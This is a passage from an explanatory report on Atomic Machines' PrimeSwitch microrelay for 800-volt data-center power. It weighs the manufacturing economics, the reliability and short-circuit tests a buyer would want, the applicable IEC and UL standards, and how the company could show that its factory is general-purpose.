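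Conventional MEMS also lose the advantage of wafer processing after sawing, when the factory has to handle each chip separately. Fitzgerald and colleagues report that the package can account for more than 70 percent of the manufacturing cost. For electrostatic switches, which need a stiff, sealed case full of protective gas, Fitzgerald put the package alone at $1 to $10 in 2021. The $1 device in the invented example would therefore be unusually cheap for a switch. Adding a $5 package to both devices wouldn't change the break-even point, but at 10 million units it would raise the costs per device from $3 and $20 to $8 and $25, which is a much smaller ratio.

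Building things one at a time can be very cheap. Petersen (2000), in *Bringing MEMS to Market*, warned MEMS developers not to dismiss this approach, because an automated line costing less than $1 million could make tens of millions of fairly complex parts a year. At 10 million parts a year for five years, the equipment would cost 2 cents per part. Manufacturers made most ordinary relays on such lines, and Petersen gave the relays' low price as one reason MEMS switches had not replaced them.

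Those lines are fast because they make the same product all day, with feeders and grippers to match, so they don't show that serial manufacturing can stay fast when the product keeps changing. Intel Capital's *Fabric8Labs Secures $50M to Expand U.S. Advanced Manufacturing Capacity* (2025) reports that Fabric8Labs, which builds parts by electroplating, was raising its capacity to tens of millions of components a year. This suggests that additive methods don't have to remain slow, although the announcement comes from an investor and concerns components, which need no assembly into a working machine.

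Petersen also argued that successful MEMS products needed a "starved market", one where customers already badly needed what the products offered. Pressure sensors succeeded when emission rules forced carmakers to control their engines better, and accelerometers succeeded with the arrival of airbags. In 2000, switches had no such market. If 800-volt data centers are one, customers may pay enough for PrimeSwitch to cover the cost of slow production while the company improves the process.

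### Can many products share the cost?

Atomic Machines says it can keep costs down because any product can use the same equipment, so the capital cost is "amortized across every product ever run on it". This is an advantage when demand is uncertain. If sales of one device fall, the factory can make another, whereas a dedicated line might stand idle. A company could also sell a few thousand units of a new device without first risking millions on it.

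But sharing a factory doesn't reduce the time each device spends in it. In the example above, a device that needs 100 minutes of station time costs $24 in equipment whether it shares the factory with ten other products or with none. Wafer foundries already share equipment, typically running dozens of products through one plant, according to Fitzgerald and colleagues. The Matter Compiler's advantage may be that it can add a new product without months or years of process development.

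The company may need other products to fill the factory. If all of the $156.3 million it plans to invest in California went into equipment that lasted five years, that equipment would cost about $31 million a year. To keep the equipment cost at $20 per device, the company would have to make more than 1.5 million devices a year, enough to put a relay on every branch and tray in 26 gigawatts of new data centers. It could also sell fewer relays at a higher price. At 100,000 a year, the price of each relay would have to cover about $310 in equipment costs, before materials and wages.

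Atomic Machines could settle most of these questions by publishing a few numbers:

- how many good PS-150s the factory makes in a day, and which station limits the rate
- the share of relays that pass the final test, out of all those started
- the full cost of each relay, including labor and equipment
- how long the factory takes to switch from one design to another
- how many engineering hours a second, unrelated device needs between a finished design and its first working unit

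The last number is the most direct test of whether the factory is general-purpose. If a small pump went from design to working device in a few weeks on the existing stations, the company would have overcome the "one product, one process" problem, even if each pump cost hundreds of dollars. If the pump needed a new station and two years of process work, then however cheaply the Matter Compiler made relays, it would be closer to a conventional MEMS foundry with better robots.

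## What has been shown so far, and what tests remain?

In early December 2026, the public evidence that PrimeSwitch works still came from Atomic Machines itself. The company had promised to show the relay at the Open Compute Project summit in October, where other suppliers presented 800-volt equipment, as *Delta Highlights Collaboration with NVIDIA in Advancing Energy-efficient 800 VDC Power* (2026) describes. Brief web and news searches found no account of what Atomic Machines showed, who saw it or whether the relay was switching a live circuit. An account may well exist, because the news search missed even Popa's launch article. Early customers have not publicly reported results either, but companies that evaluate samples rarely do.

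A CodeYourCraft article reposted by Simplify called the summit "the first public test" of whether the relay performs as claimed. A trade show is a poor place to test this. An exhibitor can show that the relay moves, and a recording of the contacts opening at low voltage would support the 50-microsecond figure. But a short circuit at 800 volts releases hundreds of joules even when the breaker works, so engineers normally test breakers in a laboratory, behind a barrier.

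### What a buyer would want to measure

An engineer choosing a breaker would first want a short-circuit test of the relay together with its bypass, with measurements of the current in the contacts and in the bypass and the voltage across both. For copper contacts, a voltage below about 13 volts throughout the transfer would rule out a lasting arc. Repeating the test dozens of times at about 4,500 amps, the peak in the earlier example, would show whether the contacts wear out.

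The relay also has to survive faults on other branches without opening. Suppose a short circuit on the next branch draws current that rises by 80 amps per microsecond, and a healthy rack's capacitors supply half of it. If the faulty branch's breaker takes 55 microseconds to detect the fault and turn off its transistors, the healthy rack's relay will by then be carrying about 2,000 amps backward. That is close to the 2,150 amps at which, by the earlier estimate, a single copper contact spot would start to melt. Opening the relay would protect it but shut down a healthy rack. Diodes could block the backward current but would produce extra heat.

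Contacts that melt can weld together when they cool. If the relay welded shut, the breaker could not stop the current, which would keep flowing through the metal even with the transistors off. A breaker further upstream would then have to open, cutting power to more racks. Buyers need to know how much current the relay can carry or close onto before it welds, and how the control circuit would detect a weld.

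Switching life needs to be tested both without load, to show when the moving parts wear out, and under load, which also wears the contacts. The number of relays tested matters as much as the number of times each one switches. If 59 relays all survive a test, a buyer can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of similar relays would survive it. To have the same confidence about 99 percent of relays, 299 would all have to survive. Even then, up to 100 of the roughly 10,000 branch relays in a 1-gigawatt data center might fail. The samples also have to come from the normal production process, since relays finished or selected by hand may be better than later ones.

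Engineers often express long-term reliability as failures per billion hours of operation. Ten thousand relays together run for about 88 million hours a year, so at 100 failures per billion hours, about nine would fail each year. The seriousness of each failure depends on its type. A relay stuck open shuts down one branch, or none if the rack has a second supply, while a relay stuck closed may go unnoticed until a fault occurs.

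The heat of soldering could damage the relay. The launch release describes the PS-150 as a surface-mount part, which factories usually attach by sending the whole circuit board through an oven at about 250 degrees Celsius. Ordinary neodymium magnets can permanently lose strength at 80 to 200 degrees, depending on the grade. If the product uses the permanent magnet described in the company's patents, it needs a more heat-resistant type, such as samarium-cobalt, or a soldering method that heats it less. Measuring the latching force before and after soldering would show whether the heat weakens the magnet.

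A full data sheet would also give:

- **Resistance after aging.** If wear or corrosion doubled the resistance to 400 micro-ohms, the relay would give off 9 watts at 150 amps. Hundreds of cycles between hot and cold, with a measurement after each batch, would show how fast it rises.
- **Temperature limits.** The buyer needs the highest terminal temperature at which the relay can carry 150 amps, because the copper around it does most of the cooling.
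- **Vibration and shock.** A jolt of 50 times gravity acts on a moving part of 150 milligrams with about 0.07 newtons. This is harmless if the contacts press together with several newtons, but it could part them if the design relies on many light contacts. A bistable relay might also change position during shipping.
- **Price, yield and production volume.** A data center operator can't design in a part that may arrive late or in small numbers, especially when nobody else makes a replacement.

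### Which safety standards apply?

No single standard covers all the possible uses of PrimeSwitch. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes separate standards for relays, contactors and breakers, and the American organization UL has its own standards or adapted versions of the IEC's. The relevant standard depends on which of these devices the manufacturer sells.

As a separate component, the PS-150 would fall under IEC 61810-1, the standard for basic electromechanical relays. The standard covers heating, insulation and endurance, and the manufacturer declares the load and number of operations for the endurance test. For the gap between open contacts, "full disconnection" requires both a minimum distance and a minimum withstand voltage, while "micro-disconnection" has no minimum distance. A relay 3 millimeters thick would more easily qualify for micro-disconnection. It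 is unclear from Holden's phrase "true galvanic isolation" which one the company means.

A contactor has to interrupt current by itself. Under IEC 60947-4-1, a DC contactor for loads with little inductance must make and break 1.5 times its rated current 50 times, then complete thousands of operations at the rated current. The PS-150 could undergo these tests only with its bypass attached.

The hardest tests are those for a complete breaker. Under IEC 60947-2, which covers ordinary low-voltage breakers, a model of this size has to complete 1,000 operations with current and 7,000 without. In the basic short-circuit test, it opens on a fault, stays open for at least three minutes, closes onto the fault and opens again. A stricter version adds another closing and opening, after which the breaker must still carry its normal current without overheating. The IEC assigned semiconductor breakers to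 a separate part, IEC 60947-10, and UL covers solid-state molded-case breakers in UL 489I. A hybrid breaker combines features of ordinary and semiconductor breakers, so its maker has to agree with the certifier on which tests apply.

Passing the ordinary short-circuit test would prove less than it seems to, because the standard's DC test circuits contain a lot of inductance, which slows the rise in current. In a 10,000-amp test with the usual time constant of 5 milliseconds, the current starts to rise at

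10,000 ÷ 5,000 = 2 amps per microsecond

In the earlier 800-volt example, the fault current rises 40 times faster than in the standard test. In the standard test, a PrimeSwitch breaker that detected the fault at 300 amps and needed another 55 microseconds would interrupt only about 410 amps. The breaker could pass this test easily and still fail in a data center, where capacitors feed the fault. A convincing test would include a large capacitor bank and very little inductance.

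Isolation may be the hardest requirement for such a small relay. A switch that protects people during maintenance has to withstand brief voltage surges across its open contacts. In the usual tables, the required surge rating for an 800-volt circuit is roughly 2,500 to 8,000 volts, depending on the grounding and on how exposed the circuit is. Atomic Machines gives only one isolation figure, 1,500 volts. If the gap between the relay's open contacts can't withstand more, a larger switch would have to provide the isolation required for maintenance.

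A breaker that its maker describes as suitable for isolation must also meet leakage limits. At slightly above its rated voltage, it may leak no more than half a milliamp per pole when new, and 2 milliamps after the switching tests. Because of the semiconductor leakage described earlier, a PrimeSwitch breaker would almost certainly need its second contact to meet these limits.

A PrimeSwitch breaker may be easier to certify inside a power rack than in a data center's overhead distribution. According to Huntington and Tu, NVIDIA's power rack can already be certified under UL 62368-1, a standard for computer and audio-visual equipment, because it keeps the 800-volt circuit within a few cabinets. A PrimeSwitch breaker inside one of those cabinets would probably count as a component of the cabinet. A breaker in the overhead distribution would be part of the building's electrical system and would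 need approval as a breaker. Huntington and Tu write that breaker selection and certification remain to be done for the row power centers.

### The SolarEdge and NVIDIA framework

In 2026, NVIDIA and its partners concluded that certifying each piece of equipment doesn't prove that the pieces will work together. That November, NVIDIA and the solar equipment maker SolarEdge published a white paper on protecting 800-volt systems. According to the magazine Electronic Design, the paper sets out the functions, evidence and validation that a safe system needs, whichever company supplies the parts. Its listed topics include zone-based protection, fault detection and isolation, and high-resistance midpoint grounding.

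NVIDIA had already explained these ideas in a white paper. Huntington and Tu divide the system into two main zones. The first runs from the power source to the tap cans, and only qualified electricians work there. If the insulation starts to deteriorate, monitors can raise an alarm and leave the power on. The second zone runs from the tap cans to the racks, where people plug in and replace equipment, so the system has to detect and disconnect faults there quickly. PrimeSwitch's current rating suits this second zone.

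Midpoint grounding would affect the design of a PrimeSwitch breaker more directly, because it would require at least one more contact per branch. Balanced resistors connect both conductors to earth, so one is about 400 volts above earth and the other about 400 volts below. The system can keep running after a first ground fault, but neither conductor is safe to touch, so a technician needs a gap in both. With solid grounding, the breaker mainly has to interrupt the positive conductor.

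A breaker maker has to show that its product can interrupt a short circuit, respond to an overload and leave faults on other branches to other breakers. It may also have to detect ground faults and arcs. A relay does none of these things by itself. Atomic Machines could on its own measure the relay's resistance, opening time, withstand voltage and mechanical life, but to show arc-free interruption, it has to test the relay with a particular bypass, sensor and control circuit. Only someone with a complete network, including racks and power sources, can show that the right breaker opens and the other racks stay on.

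Simulation will come before most of those network tests. Huntington and Tu say that NVIDIA will set the first limits from computer models, including a limit on wiring inductance. The designer of a PrimeSwitch breaker may therefore not be free to add inductance to shrink the bypass. Atomic Machines could help its case by publishing a relay model that other companies can use in their simulations, along with the measurements behind it.

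The framework's publishers have commercial interests. Compound Semiconductor's *Infineon and SolarEdge extend collaboration* reports that SolarEdge is designing a solid-state breaker for 800-volt data centers with Infineon's silicon-carbide transistors. SolarEdge also wants to sell the converter that supplies such a system. In November it had the conversion stage running under load in its laboratory, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *SolarEdge develops 800 VDC power for AI data centres* (2026). These interests don't make the framework unfair to mechanical contacts, and Huntington and Tu name both hybrid and solid-state breakers as fast forms of protection. But companies that compete with SolarEdge would give more weight to a test plan from an independent laboratory.

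### Testing the factory

Even perfect test results for PrimeSwitch would not show that the Matter Compiler is a general-purpose factory, because a factory designed only for relays could also make an excellent relay. A 300-amp version would add little evidence, since it would probably use similar contacts, coils and magnets.

A small pump, which the company already uses as an example, would be much more informative. It needs sealed channels, valves and a part that pushes liquid, and its materials have to survive contact with that liquid. To make the test convincing, the company could:

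1. let an outside engineer choose the pump's main requirements
2. publish those requirements and a list of the factory's existing stations and materials before starting
3. record every change to the equipment and every hour of process work
4. build enough pumps to measure the yield, and have someone else test them
5. return to making relays and check that their quality hasn't changed

The third step needs a clear definition of process work. Choosing a new laser power from existing data is routine setup, like changing a drill's speed. Spending six months developing a coating that sticks to a new plastic is process development, even if the coating then runs on an existing station. Without a published record, the company could describe both as programming.

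If the pump worked without such development, the same stations would have made two very different machines. That is more than most MEMS factories can do, but it wouldn't show that the factory can make any micro-machine. Testing the factory on several devices chosen by outsiders would give a rough success rate. If it made eight out of ten, the true rate for similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent.

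The same trial could test the claims about AI. If Atomic Machines published the first process graph its software produced for the pump and every correction its engineers made to it, readers could see how much of the design and planning the AI had done.
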